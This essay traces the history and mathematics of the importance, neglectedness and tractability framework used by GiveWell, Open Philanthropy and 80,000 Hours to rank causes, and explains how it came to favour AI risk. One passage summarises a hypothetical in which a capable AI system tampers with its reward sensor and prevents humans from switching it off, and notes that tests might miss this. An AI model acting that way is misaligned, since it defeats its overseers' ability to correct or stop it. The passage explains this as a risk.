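# The importance, neglectedness and tractability framework and how it favored AI risk

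## What is the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework for?

The importance, neglectedness and tractability framework is a way of comparing social problems by how much good an extra dollar or worker would do on each. Its users rate each problem's importance (how much better the world would be if it were solved), neglectedness (how few resources already go to it) and tractability (how much progress more resources would bring), then weigh the three ratings together. GiveWell Labs, 80,000 Hours and researchers in Oxford developed the framework, mostly between 2012 and 2017, for people deciding where to give money or spend a career. In the same years, it helped put risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at or near the top of their priorities.

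Most of these people took part in effective altruism, which Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes as a field of research and a community of people who look for the most effective ways to help others and act on what they find. GiveWell is an American charity evaluator, and its project GiveWell Labs compared whole fields of giving. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It says it has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). 80,000 Hours, named after the rough length of a working life, researches which careers do the most good.

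The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, in Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. The institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared its office, ran the Global Priorities Project, which advised policy makers and philanthropists on priorities. The project's lead researcher estimated that it had around one and a half full-time people (Grace, 2014, *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*).

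### Which problem, before which charity

Someone with $100,000 for malaria can compare malaria charities and pick the best-run one, but they still wouldn't know whether the money should go to malaria rather than prison reform or asteroid tracking. Similarly, a graduate choosing between job offers from two environmental groups has already made the larger decision to work on the environment, and probably gave it less thought.

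Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, believed that large foundations made the same mistake. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, a 2012 post by Karnofsky, described how the philanthropist or the foundation's president usually picked broad areas, such as education or the environment, almost entirely "from the heart". The staff then talked to people in the field, drew up a strategy, and looked for organizations to fund. Karnofsky had few complaints about the staff's part. The choice of area seemed to have the most room for improvement. Philanthropists asked the fewest critical questions about it, and Karnofsky guessed that it accounted for most of the variation in how much good they did.

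Karnofsky labeled that a working hypothesis. Some of the figures that made it attractive come from a single field, global health. As Sandberg recounts, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, showed that health programs in poor countries differed in cost-effectiveness by many factors of ten, so a funder who failed to prioritize could easily lose 99% of the achievable benefit. But it doesn't follow that whole fields differ from one another by as much. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the lead researcher at the Global Priorities Project, took a more moderate view in the conversation with Grace, saying that cost-effectiveness varied quite a lot between different things, but not enormously.

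At this stage, a donor chooses a "cause", which is a set of related problems that it makes sense to treat as one option because the people who work on them and fund them share knowledge. Malaria control is a cause, and so is the reform of farming practices that hurt animals. Grouping problems this way is useful because the knowledge a specialist gains on one grant carries over to the next. *Strategic Cause Selection*, the page that has since replaced Karnofsky's post, explains that Coefficient Giving hires a specialist to lead each fund and commits for several years because newcomers often cannot see the best opportunities. Cotton-Barratt disliked the term "cause prioritization", partly because people thought it had to do with causation.

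### What the next dollar does

A new donation cannot change what a charity has already achieved, so a donor's decision should depend on the marginal return rather than the average return. The marginal return is the good done by the next dollar or the next worker.

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013), Ben Todd describes what happens as funding for bed nets against malaria grows. Funders first cover the places with the most malaria, where the need is acute. Further nets go to people at lower risk and do less good. Eventually almost everyone has a net, and another one is useless. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before.

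A program's average results can overstate what more money would achieve. Suppose the first million nets save 1,000 lives, the second million 400 and the third million 50. The program has saved an average of about 480 lives per million nets, but a donor who funds the fourth million should expect to save fewer than 50.

The essay *Effective Altruism*, on the blog Thing of Things, applies the same reasoning to a single charity, an imaginary foundation that researches rare diseases in puppies. The foundation is rich and would pay for its research anyway, so a new gift goes to hiring one more professional puppy cuddler, though the donor believes it paid for medicine. Charities rarely know which activity a given donation made possible, but if their managers pay for the important things first, an extra donation achieves more at a charity that has less money.

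Many projects might also fail outright, and these groups compare them by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A grant with one chance in ten of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a grant certain to save 80. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic has to take improbable disasters seriously if they are large enough.

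The number of lives saved is a coarse measure, since much of medicine relieves illness without preventing a death. Health economists therefore count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is one year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. A treatment that takes a patient from half health to full health for ten years adds five QALYs.

### Why there are three factors

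Importance, which 80,000 Hours later called scale, is how much solving a problem would improve the world. It depends on how many individuals the problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness, the opposite of "crowdedness", is how few resources already go to the problem. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress extra resources would bring.

None of these three factors is enough alone. Todd observes in the 80,000 Hours post that a perpetual motion machine would be extremely good to have, because it would supply free energy forever, but it is impossible to build. The problem is also neglected, since hardly any serious engineer works on it, but it would still be a hopeless way to spend a career.

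Todd's other example is a paramedic giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) to someone whose heart has stopped. A life is at stake and there is a known way to help, so the problem is important and tractable. A bystander who pushes the paramedic aside to do the same thing achieves nothing, because someone is already doing it. A problem can also be easy to solve and neglected but too small to bother with, like a missing sign on a quiet street.

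Crowding is usually a matter of degree. According to Coefficient Giving, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. That is about twelve times as much per death. By this measure, tuberculosis research is the more neglected cause. Whether another dollar would do more good there also depends on tractability, including how hard the two diseases are to treat.

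Lead poisoning is a problem that Coefficient Giving thought was important, neglected and tractable. The estimates on its pages range from about one million to over one and a half million deaths a year. Before 2024, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem, around a hundredth of what malaria or tuberculosis received. There was also evidence that officials could reduce it. After a 2019 study found lead in turmeric sold in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving set up a lead fund in 2024, which spent $42 million in its first year.

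Few causes have a result as clear as the turmeric one. *Effective Altruism* calls tractability one of the most controversial of the three factors because judging it depends so heavily on how one thinks the world works. Anyone can look up how many people a disease kills and roughly what governments spend on it, but there is no comparable figure for how hard it is to persuade a government to change its policy. The tractability of research is even harder to judge. Cotton-Barratt gave Grace the example of nuclear fusion, where people have some idea how good success would be and little idea how difficult it is, but still have to decide on a budget.

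### Why not simply calculate?

Coefficient Giving describes the three factors as proxies for cost-effectiveness, or how much good each dollar does. In 2013, 80,000 Hours advised against starting with direct estimates of cost-effectiveness because very little of the necessary data existed. A detailed model would also take a long time, might leave out whatever was hard to quantify, and would be difficult for other people to check. 80,000 Hours recommended comparing two causes side by side on a checklist and, if neither clearly won, finding the biggest uncertainties and taking them to experts. A numerical model could come afterwards, as one piece of evidence among several.

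According to Grace's record, Cotton-Barratt was keener on numbers, because an explicit model gives people something definite to disagree about, even before anyone knows how to model the problem properly. But Cotton-Barratt also warned that people can leave out a factor without noticing, give a factor too much weight because it is in the model, or be "duped by thinking you have a formula". The warning matters here because the framework later acquired a formula.

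A dollar buys the same things whoever gives it, so one ranking of causes can serve many donors. A ranking is harder to apply to careers because workers have different skills. A cause that badly needs chemists may have little use for a lawyer, and a cause that is short of money may have plenty of applicants. 80,000 Hours therefore kept the ranking of causes separate from the question of who should work on which. Todd still thought that people usually gave too much weight to their personal fit with a cause, and that the differences between causes were often larger than the differences in fit, especially for someone at the start of a career.

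### What "AI risk" meant

Around 2014 to 2016, these groups used "AI risk" to mean accidents with, and misuse of, AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short investigation from 2015, gives the examples of someone building an extremely powerful system with values at odds with humanity's interests, and someone turning the technology into a weapon or a tool of social control.

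An accident here mainly means that an AI system pursues its programmed goal in a way its programmers did not intend. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's 2016 essay arguing for the cause, starts from a program that the AI company DeepMind had built to play Atari games. The program learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behavior to increase a numerical reward, in this case the game score. This produces good play in a video game, but a much more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and keeping anyone from switching the system off. That would be a correct solution to the problem as its programmers had formally stated it. The behavior might also appear only after the system had become sophisticated and had a great deal of real-world data, in which case earlier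 tests would have shown nothing wrong.

Misuse is easier to picture than loss of control. Karnofsky had in mind authoritarian rulers, terrorists and others who might get hold of technologies that advanced AI had helped invent. Open Philanthropy's staff said in 2015 that the most active organizations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, had focused on loss of control and had done less on weapons and social control, which seemed potentially as important.

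Open Philanthropy mostly left lost jobs and rising inequality out of its AI risk cause. Karnofsky expected these effects to come gradually, leaving time to respond, and to do less extreme damage. They were also somewhat less neglected. So the framework's criteria helped determine what the cause included as well as how it rated.

These groups had two terms for the kind of damage Karnofsky had in mind. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm grave enough to set back civilization worldwide. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. Usage varied, as GiveWell (2015) pointed out. Open Philanthropy counted a risk as globally catastrophic if it could worsen humanity's course over the very long term. Researchers at the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute set the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth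 of the world's population, or something comparably bad (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, as quoted by ScienceAlert). A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but people might recover from it, whereas they could not recover from extinction.

Hardly anyone worked on these dangers from AI. In a 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy found a few small institutes, the two best known of which each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and one large gift of $10 million from Elon Musk. Yet the following year 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first among ten promising causes. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a reference page on the ratings, AI risk scored as over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last.

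It is strange that a general method favored AI risk. Health in poor countries had bed nets, trials and deaths that researchers could count, while AI risk concerned machines that nobody had built. The small number of people working on AI risk even raised its rating, because the framework treats an empty field as a sign that good opportunities remain. But a field can also be empty because its problem can't be solved, as with perpetual motion.

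## Who devised the three criteria, and how did their meaning change?

Several people worked out the criteria over about five years. Karnofsky and colleagues at GiveWell Labs produced the first version, 80,000 Hours borrowed it in 2013, and Cotton-Barratt supplied formal definitions in late 2014. Accounts differ on when the framework began. The EA Forum's wiki page *ITN framework*, named for the criteria's initials, credits Karnofsky and dates it to around 2013. The philosopher Michael Plant, in *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, traces it to GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas*, a post from May 2014. By then Karnofsky had been working on criteria for at least two years, having started with a different list.

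### Four qualities of a good cause

In May 2012, when Coefficient Giving was still GiveWell Labs, Karnofsky listed four qualities to look for in a cause in *Strategic Cause Selection*. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and a better one that someone can describe. The people who need the change should be unlikely to get it by paying for it or pressuring a government. Few other strong philanthropists should be working on the cause, and those who are should be getting good results.

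The gap corresponds to importance, and the shortage of customers, voters and donors to what GiveWell Labs later called crowdedness. Tractability was not a separate criterion. Looking for fields with successful funders is also in tension with looking for fields with few funders. Karnofsky had heard of a philanthropist who wanted to stay out of global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities, and he thought this reasoning was only partly right. If the existing funders' projects keep succeeding, that is some reason to think there are more good ones to fund. In the later versions, a field's past success could still count toward its tractability, but the money already in the field counted against funding it.

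A week later, in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) reduced the list to "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". He knew of no established philanthropist who explicitly chose causes that way. To find underinvestment, GiveWell Labs looked at what 82 foundations worked on. Two had programs on open access to research, but Karnofsky knew of none making a concerted effort to improve the incentives that academics face. That gap helped make "meta-research" one of four priority causes, along with scientific research, global health and nutrition, and global catastrophic risks.

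### Three questions in twenty hours

GiveWell began by looking for the best charities, and GiveWell Labs by looking for the best projects. In *GiveWell Labs Update*, published in April, Karnofsky (2013) shifted the focus of study from projects to causes. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, published in May, explained that it was very hard to judge a project without knowing the field around it. For example, GiveWell's staff already knew the work of the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, but they still had to survey its other funders to get even a basic sense of its situation.

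GiveWell Labs asked three questions about every cause: what the problem is, what people could do about it, and who else is working on it. Karnofsky looked for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to their importance, tractability and available opportunities. Low funding alone didn't make a cause promising, because a field with few opportunities might already have all the money it could use.

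Karnofsky also chose not to count a lack of ready projects against a cause, because a funder may have to commit to a field before finding anything to fund there. Few interventions had strong formal evidence, and looking only at those mostly led back to global health and nutrition.

GiveWell Labs used what it called shallow investigations to answer the three questions. An investigator chose two or three people who knew a field well, asked them who worked in it and what they were trying to do, read whatever they sent and wrote up the results. Each investigation took about 20 hours, though the one on climate change took much longer. A medium-depth investigation covered the same questions with around 30 conversations over several months. GiveWell Labs had published ten shallow investigations by September 2013 (Karnofsky 2013, *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*). Most of that year's investigations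 concerned global catastrophic risks or US policy. Open Philanthropy later explained that the staff had picked topics partly for how well they suited this kind of research.

The staff had doubts about working so fast. Notes from GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013) describe a plan for even shorter investigations, each taking 10 to 12 hours and including two conversations. Some feared that these would lead to arbitrary decisions, made with more confidence than if nobody had investigated at all. They agreed that the choice of experts mattered most. But someone who has spent a career in a field may well think it needs more money, and two conversations leave little room to correct for that.

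Karnofsky defended the method in August 2013 in a phone discussion with Robert Wiblin, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Nick Beckstead, transcribed as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). Karnofsky said that before a shallow investigation, the staff knew about as much as someone who had read a New Yorker article on the subject, and that afterwards they had a more realistic picture of what people were doing and what room there was for a new donor. Karnofsky's favorite question at the time was about crowdedness, because it was "a very answerable question".

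Another participant wanted GiveWell to spend more time on long-run effects, such as how lower infant mortality might change a country over 50 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that such questions were very important but expected the answers to be guesswork. A rough calculation about the next several thousand years was very unlikely to persuade him to drop a cause that looked promising and uncrowded. Crowdedness gained influence partly because an outsider could learn about it quickly. That speed is a good reason to ask about crowdedness first, but it doesn't show that crowdedness predicts how much good a donation will do.

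GiveWell Labs did not rule out crowded causes, either. Its September 2013 list of candidates for deeper study included malaria control, a relatively well-funded area. Karnofsky thought some parts of malaria control lacked money, and that more giving could have very strong marginal returns even in the well-funded parts, such as bed nets.

### 80,000 Hours borrows the names

In spring 2013, GiveWell expected to keep putting substantial weight on an issue's importance, tractability and "room for more funding". That December, 80,000 Hours published its own framework, which took the names "important", "tractable" and "uncrowded" from GiveWell Labs. 80,000 Hours also credited conversations with around 100 people about their careers, and the methods of Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism's strategy team and the Copenhagen Consensus.

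The Copenhagen Consensus Center pays leading economists to compare interventions across many causes by estimating the benefits and costs of particular interventions. In *Cause prioritization research*, an overview from about 2014, Grace put the center's budget at $1–2 million and reported that the British government had cited its work when investing $4 billion in nutrition. 80,000 Hours recommended consulting such cost-benefit estimates where they existed.

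Grace also warned that people in effective altruism might agree with one another more than usual for social reasons. The warning applies to the three criteria, which GiveWell Labs and 80,000 Hours both used. Cotton-Barratt, Shulman and Beckstead all commented on the 80,000 Hours post, and Shulman and Beckstead had been on the call with Karnofsky four months earlier. The two organizations' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the criteria were right.

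80,000 Hours called a cause tractable if there were definite interventions with strong evidence behind them, such as randomized trials, a widely accepted theory or a track record of success. This was stricter than Karnofsky's approach. AI risk would have done badly on this test because the machines in question didn't exist yet, so nobody could have run trials on them or built a record of making them safe.

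80,000 Hours considered a cause uncrowded, or said it had "room for more resources", if more resources would lead to more promising interventions. It recommended asking experts or the relevant organizations whether they would. GiveWell had often found that causes that looked uncrowded from outside were much less promising on closer study.

These definitions overlapped. In its checklist, 80,000 Hours asked under tractability whether well-defined interventions existed, and under crowdedness whether there were definite opportunities that nobody was taking. A cause with nothing good to fund would lose credit twice for the same fault.

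### Ratings in words

In May 2014, GiveWell Labs applied the criteria to American policy in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, grouping causes by the criterion on which they stood out. The most tractable were "windows of opportunity", where policy seemed unusually ripe for change over the next several years. Judging tractability here meant forecasting politics and had little to do with trials. The most important causes were "ambitious longshots". The "green fields" were at least moderately important and potentially tractable, and Coefficient Giving described them as extremely "empty".

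Coefficient Giving also published a spreadsheet of its views. A version from shortly after it hired a criminal justice specialist rates 24 US policy causes in words, including these six:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Crowdedness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice reform | Moderate | Unusual window of opportunity | Moderate | Full-time focus |
| Labor mobility | Very high | Appears low | Very low | Top priority for general staff |
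| Land use reform | Moderate | Highly uncertain | Very low | Top priority for general staff |
| Organ donation | Low to moderate | Highly uncertain | Very low | Second priority for general staff |
| Health care policy | High | Highly uncertain | High | Not prioritized |
| Climate change | High | Highly uncertain | High | Not prioritized |

Labor mobility means letting more people cross borders to work. Karnofsky had proposed it in 2013 because research suggested extraordinarily large benefits from looser immigration rules, and few people in the United States persistently argued for them on humanitarian grounds. It became a priority even though change seemed unlikely. Criminal justice reform was only moderately important and already had several large funders, but there was a window of opportunity for change. The staff weighed these trade-offs by judgment, and their spreadsheet has no total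 score.

Twenty of the 24 causes have the same tractability rating, "highly uncertain", so the staff had to compare them mainly on importance and crowdedness. Crowdedness distinguished the causes better. The staff were doing some work on all four causes rated "very low" for crowdedness (labor mobility, land use reform, organ donation and lead in soil). They had not prioritized any of the three rated "high", which were climate change, health care and improving democracy, although they rated all three as highly important. The staff may have had other reasons for these choices, since they rated the need for a full-time specialist as low for all four uncrowded causes and as moderate or high for the three crowded ones.

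The organization kept using the criteria informally. Emily Oehlsen, its managing director, describes them in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024) as a way to find outlier opportunities, alongside direct calculations of benefit per dollar. Coefficient Giving now says that it does not require a cause to be neglected in order to fund it.

### From evidence to expected progress

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, used the three factors in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. According to Plant, this was still the qualitative version, which ranked larger, more solvable and more neglected causes higher but gave no way to decide how much extra scale made up for less neglect. The philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested to Plant that people were implicitly making such trade-offs anyway. Plant answered that nobody had explained why the factors could be traded off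 against each other, or at what rate.

80,000 Hours first published its article on comparing problems by expected impact in April 2016. It announced a rewrite in February 2017, in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. The new version drew on Cotton-Barratt's mathematics and renamed importance "scale", tractability "solvability" and uncrowdedness "neglectedness".

Solvability came to mean the share of the remaining problem that one would expect to solve by doubling the direct effort on it. The current version of 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* lists rigorous evidence for an intervention as only one of four rules of thumb for estimating that share. The others are promising ideas that someone could test cheaply, theoretical reasons to expect progress, and interventions that are unlikely to work but would make a huge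 contribution if they did.

The estimate is an expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction. Suppose that doubling the money for bed nets would certainly cut malaria deaths by 5%, and that doubling the money for an untried technology would have a one in 20 chance of ending them. Both get the same rating, although the nets have been tested in trials and the technology's odds are only somebody's estimate. Under the 2013 definition, the nets would have been far more tractable.

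80,000 Hours wanted a method that worked where ordinary cost-effectiveness estimates were extremely hard, as in political advocacy, original research and fields with no known interventions. AI risk fitted that description well. Under the new definition, a small expected gain could count without the proof that the old one had required, and a large enough scale can outweigh a low solvability rating.

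This made the rating depend more on judgment. 80,000 Hours starts by assuming that an intervention isn't very effective and revises that view according to the strength of the evidence. It also says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score. Where a problem needs new techniques, the score usually comes from judgment, ideally based on a survey of experts. If one expert thinks doubling the effort would solve 1% of a problem and another thinks 0.1%, their ratings differ by a factor of ten, and there may be no data to show which is right.

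Neglectedness became a count of the dollars, full-time staff or active supporters already committed to a problem. This is easier to check than an expert's opinion about room for more resources, but it measures something different. Under the 2013 definition, a field was uncrowded only if extra resources would lead to promising work, so perpetual motion did not qualify. Under the new definition, perpetual motion is extremely neglected, and only the solvability rating can rule it out. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it, but considers society's ways of doing good so inefficient that neglect is encouraging, other things being equal.

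Views of importance also changed. 80,000 Hours generally valued long-run effects more than immediate ones in 2013, but recommended considering both because immediate effects were much easier to evaluate. In the current article, assessing scale means, in practice, judging which issues matter most for future generations. Karnofsky had expected estimates of such effects to be mostly guesswork.

One reader pointed out in a comment on the 2017 announcement that solvability, as newly defined, depends partly on how much money a problem already receives, so it no longer measures only how hard the problem is. Suppose a drug will cost $1 billion to develop. If the project has $1 million, doubling its budget pays for another 0.1% of the work, but if it has $10 million, doubling pays for another 1%. The drug then looks ten times as solvable, though developing it is no easier. The reader guessed that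 neglectedness would make up for this, and it does, because the project with $10 million is also ten times less neglected and the two changes cancel when the ratings are multiplied.

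## How do three ratings combine into the good done by an extra dollar?

The drug project's two changes cancel because, under the definitions that 80,000 Hours adopted in 2017, the three factors multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase / extra dollar)

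The three fractions are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The share of the problem solved is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. The proportional increase in resources cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. If people already spend R dollars on a problem, one more dollar is a proportional increase of 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R.

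Suppose that ridding the world of a disease would save 2 million QALYs, that donors spend $20 million on it, and that 1% more money would solve another 0.1% of the problem. Importance is then 2 million QALYs for the whole problem, tractability is 0.1% divided by 1%, or 0.1, and neglectedness is one in 20 million. Their product is 0.01 QALYs per dollar, or $100 per QALY. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since an extra $200,000 (1% of spending) would save 2,000 QALYs (0.1% of the total).

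In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) called this factorization "mathematically trivial", because it takes the value of a little extra work and inserts terms that cancel out. It is useful because each piece is easier to interpret and measure than the whole. But the terms cancel only if all three factors describe the same problem. Someone who counted the harm from every cancer but only the money spent on pancreatic cancer would get an impressive but meaningless answer, so 80,000 Hours advises assessing scale and neglectedness together.

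Strictly, the formula needs the effect of a very small increase in resources, but 80,000 Hours asks what doubling them would achieve, which is easier to picture. This usually makes little difference, but it can matter a lot for a project with a funding threshold. If a project needs $15 million and has $10 million, doubling its funding would finish it, while the next dollar would do nothing.

### The shape of the returns curve

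The formula holds whatever the relationship between money and progress, as long as tractability is assessed at the problem's current level of resources. The forum writer finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, therefore calls the formula "assumption-free", but adds that on its own it isn't informative about the prospects for future work.

Let u(R) be the total good that R dollars do, and let U be the good done by solving the whole problem. The good done by the next dollar is the slope of u at R, written u′(R). Tractability is then R × u′(R) / U. Multiplying it by importance, U, and by neglectedness, 1/R, cancels the factors U and R and leaves u′(R).

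A donor who learns that a cause receives $10 million rather than $1 billion has learned nothing about how much good the next dollar would do, unless the donor also knows how tractability changes with spending. People tend to guess tractability from the nature of the problem, look up the spending separately, and multiply the ratings. This is safe if tractability stays about the same as resources grow, which happens only under logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress.

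If total progress instead grows with the square root of resources, four times the money brings twice the progress, so returns diminish more slowly than under a logarithmic curve. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) also cites Karnofsky's rough intuition that giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Karnofsky meant this for a particular range of funding, but a curve that behaved this way throughout would lie between the logarithmic and square-root curves. The table shows what happens to a single problem when its resources grow tenfold.

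| Returns curve | Neglectedness | Tractability | Good done by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Falls 10 times | Unchanged | Falls 10 times |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | Falls 10 times | Rises 2 times | Falls 5 times |
| Square root | Falls 10 times | Rises about 3.2 times | Falls about 3.2 times |
| Straight line | Falls 10 times | Rises 10 times | Unchanged |

The gaps widen when spending differs more between causes. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a ratio of at least 3,000. If the two causes were otherwise alike, logarithmic returns would make the next dollar at least 3,000 times as valuable when spent against factory farming. Under square-root returns, a ratio of 3,000 would make it about 55 times as valuable.

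Oehlsen's description of Open Philanthropy's method relies on the weaker claim that most causes have diminishing marginal returns. That claim is enough to justify moving money from a worse cause to a better one until their marginal returns are equal, but not enough to justify 1/R. 80,000 Hours makes the stronger claim that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". Much of the argument for this comes from work Cotton-Barratt published in 2014 and 2015.

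### One problem of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (July 2014), Cotton-Barratt started with problems so poorly understood that nobody could say how hard they were even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or producing a machine superintelligence. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but anyone can estimate what it would cost.

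In the model, spending on such a problem achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, D, at which point the problem is completely solved. People don't know D, so their expectation of success rises gradually as spending passes each possible value of D, rather than in a single step.

How it rises depends on how they spread their uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt's test for deep ignorance was that no tenfold range, such as $1 million to $10 million, should have more than about a 30% chance of containing D. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, beliefs like these form a wide, low hump. Cotton-Barratt replaced the hump with a flat-topped box running from x, the least the solution could plausibly cost, to y, the most. Inside the box, every doubling of cost is equally likely to contain D. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is therefore:

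log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose a solution will cost somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion. That range spans about ten doublings, so if each is equally likely to be the one that reaches the solution, each has about a 10% chance. Going from $1 million to $2 million then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from $100 million to $200 million, which costs a hundred times as much. An extra $1 million adds about 1.4 percentage points when $10 million has already been spent, but only about 0.14 when $100 million has.

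These odds apply before work begins. Someone who has spent $100 million without success has learned that the solution costs more than that, so all the remaining probability lies between $100 million and $1 billion. The next $1 million then has about a 0.4% chance of succeeding, against about 2% for someone who has spent $10 million and failed. With this correction, a tenfold increase in spending cuts the return about fivefold. If the starting point is a Pareto distribution instead, the return falls exactly tenfold, because the next dollar's chance of success is a constant divided by z, the money already spent. The formula for the first case also contains the factor 1/z.

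The box is a crude approximation, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged, and it fails when people know something definite about the cost. If a project includes a routine part that will certainly cost $1,000, the first $999 cannot complete the project. If a slow but sure method would cost $100,000, success has a good chance of coming at exactly that point. Even when people don't know the total cost, they may know that a solution isn't close, just as they know that an extra $100 will not produce a working fusion reactor today.

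### How tractability got a number

A chance of success is not yet a benefit. Somebody will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so the main effect of extra research is to bring the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, compared spending a dollar on research now with keeping it for a year and spending it then. If B is the benefit of having the solution one year sooner, the dollar spent now is worth:

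k × B / z

Here z is all the money spent on the problem so far, and k is a number that depends on how hard the problem looks. Cotton-Barratt noticed that these terms matched the three factors, with B as scale, 1/z as neglectedness and k as tractability. Until then it had been fairly clear how to put numbers on scale and neglectedness, but not on tractability.

Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model and took the match as some evidence that it was robust. The evidence is modest. The term 1/z comes from assuming that every doubling of cost is equally likely to contain the answer, and the size of the benefit would multiply the result in almost any model of this kind. The more useful result is the expression for k:

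k = p / ln(y/z)

Here, p is the chance that the problem will be solved by the time total spending reaches y, and ln is the natural logarithm. If someone expects a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a thousand times the amount spent so far, k is 0.5 / ln(1000), or about 0.07.

A problem can still score very low on tractability. For a perpetual motion machine, p and k are both close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but it is certainly not close, so present spending is still below the range in which the problem might be solved. Cotton-Barratt handled such cases with an extra multiplier for how plausible success is at the current level of spending. But when a problem might be easy or might be extremely hard, the logarithm shrinks the effect of that uncertainty on k. If one person thinks the solution will take ten times the spending so far and another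 thinks ten million times, their cost estimates differ by a factor of a million, but their values of k differ only by a factor of seven if they agree on p.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, and called this fortunate, since it involves the most guesswork.

The calculation so far assumes a single funder. For a donor who joins others, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the others would not change their plans in response, that their spending would keep growing at a steady rate, and that the solution would be worth the same whenever it came. The value of an extra dollar is then approximately B × p / (annual spending × ln(y/z)). Neglectedness in this version depends on annual spending instead of total past spending. The two measures rank fields similarly if budgets have grown steadily at similar rates, but a field whose funding has fallen sharply looks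 far more neglected by its annual budget than by its total past spending.

Cotton-Barratt tried the formula on nuclear fusion with illustrative figures. These were a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, annual spending of $5 billion, and an even chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much. The result is $22 of benefit per dollar. Raising the 100 to 10,000 would only halve the answer, but doubling the yearly benefit would double it. Cotton-Barratt thought the modeling assumptions would usually throw the answer off by no more than a factor of two or three, not counting mistakes in the figures people put into the formula.

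Multiplying the averages of three uncertain factors can also give the wrong answer if the factors are correlated. finm imagines a box that is equally likely to hold either of two puzzles. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other is trivial and pays $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is worth less than $1, because the $1,000 prize is almost impossible to win. An estimate for AI risk would be too high for the same reason if safety research helped least in the scenarios where AI is most dangerous.

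### A field of many problems

The model of unknown difficulty describes expected results. A donor to a single project will see it succeed or fail, not a logarithmic curve. In a field with many separate problems, the actual successes can add up to such a curve, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed that they usually do. It is a law only in the sense that Moore's law is, as a good first approximation.

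A companion piece explains the mechanism. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that on average the hard ones are worth no more than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, they will solve the first group for $10 million, the second for another $100 million and the third for another $1 billion. Each group yields the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the last, so progress grows with the logarithm of spending.

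This requires that difficulties spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten, and that difficulty and benefit are not closely related. It also requires that no single discovery be worth far more than the rest, because such a discovery would put a large jump in the curve. For a field with one such discovery, Cotton-Barratt suggested going back to the model of a single problem. It is a matter of opinion whether AI safety is a field of many useful results or one big problem that researchers either solve or don't. We should expect its track record to follow the law only in the first case.

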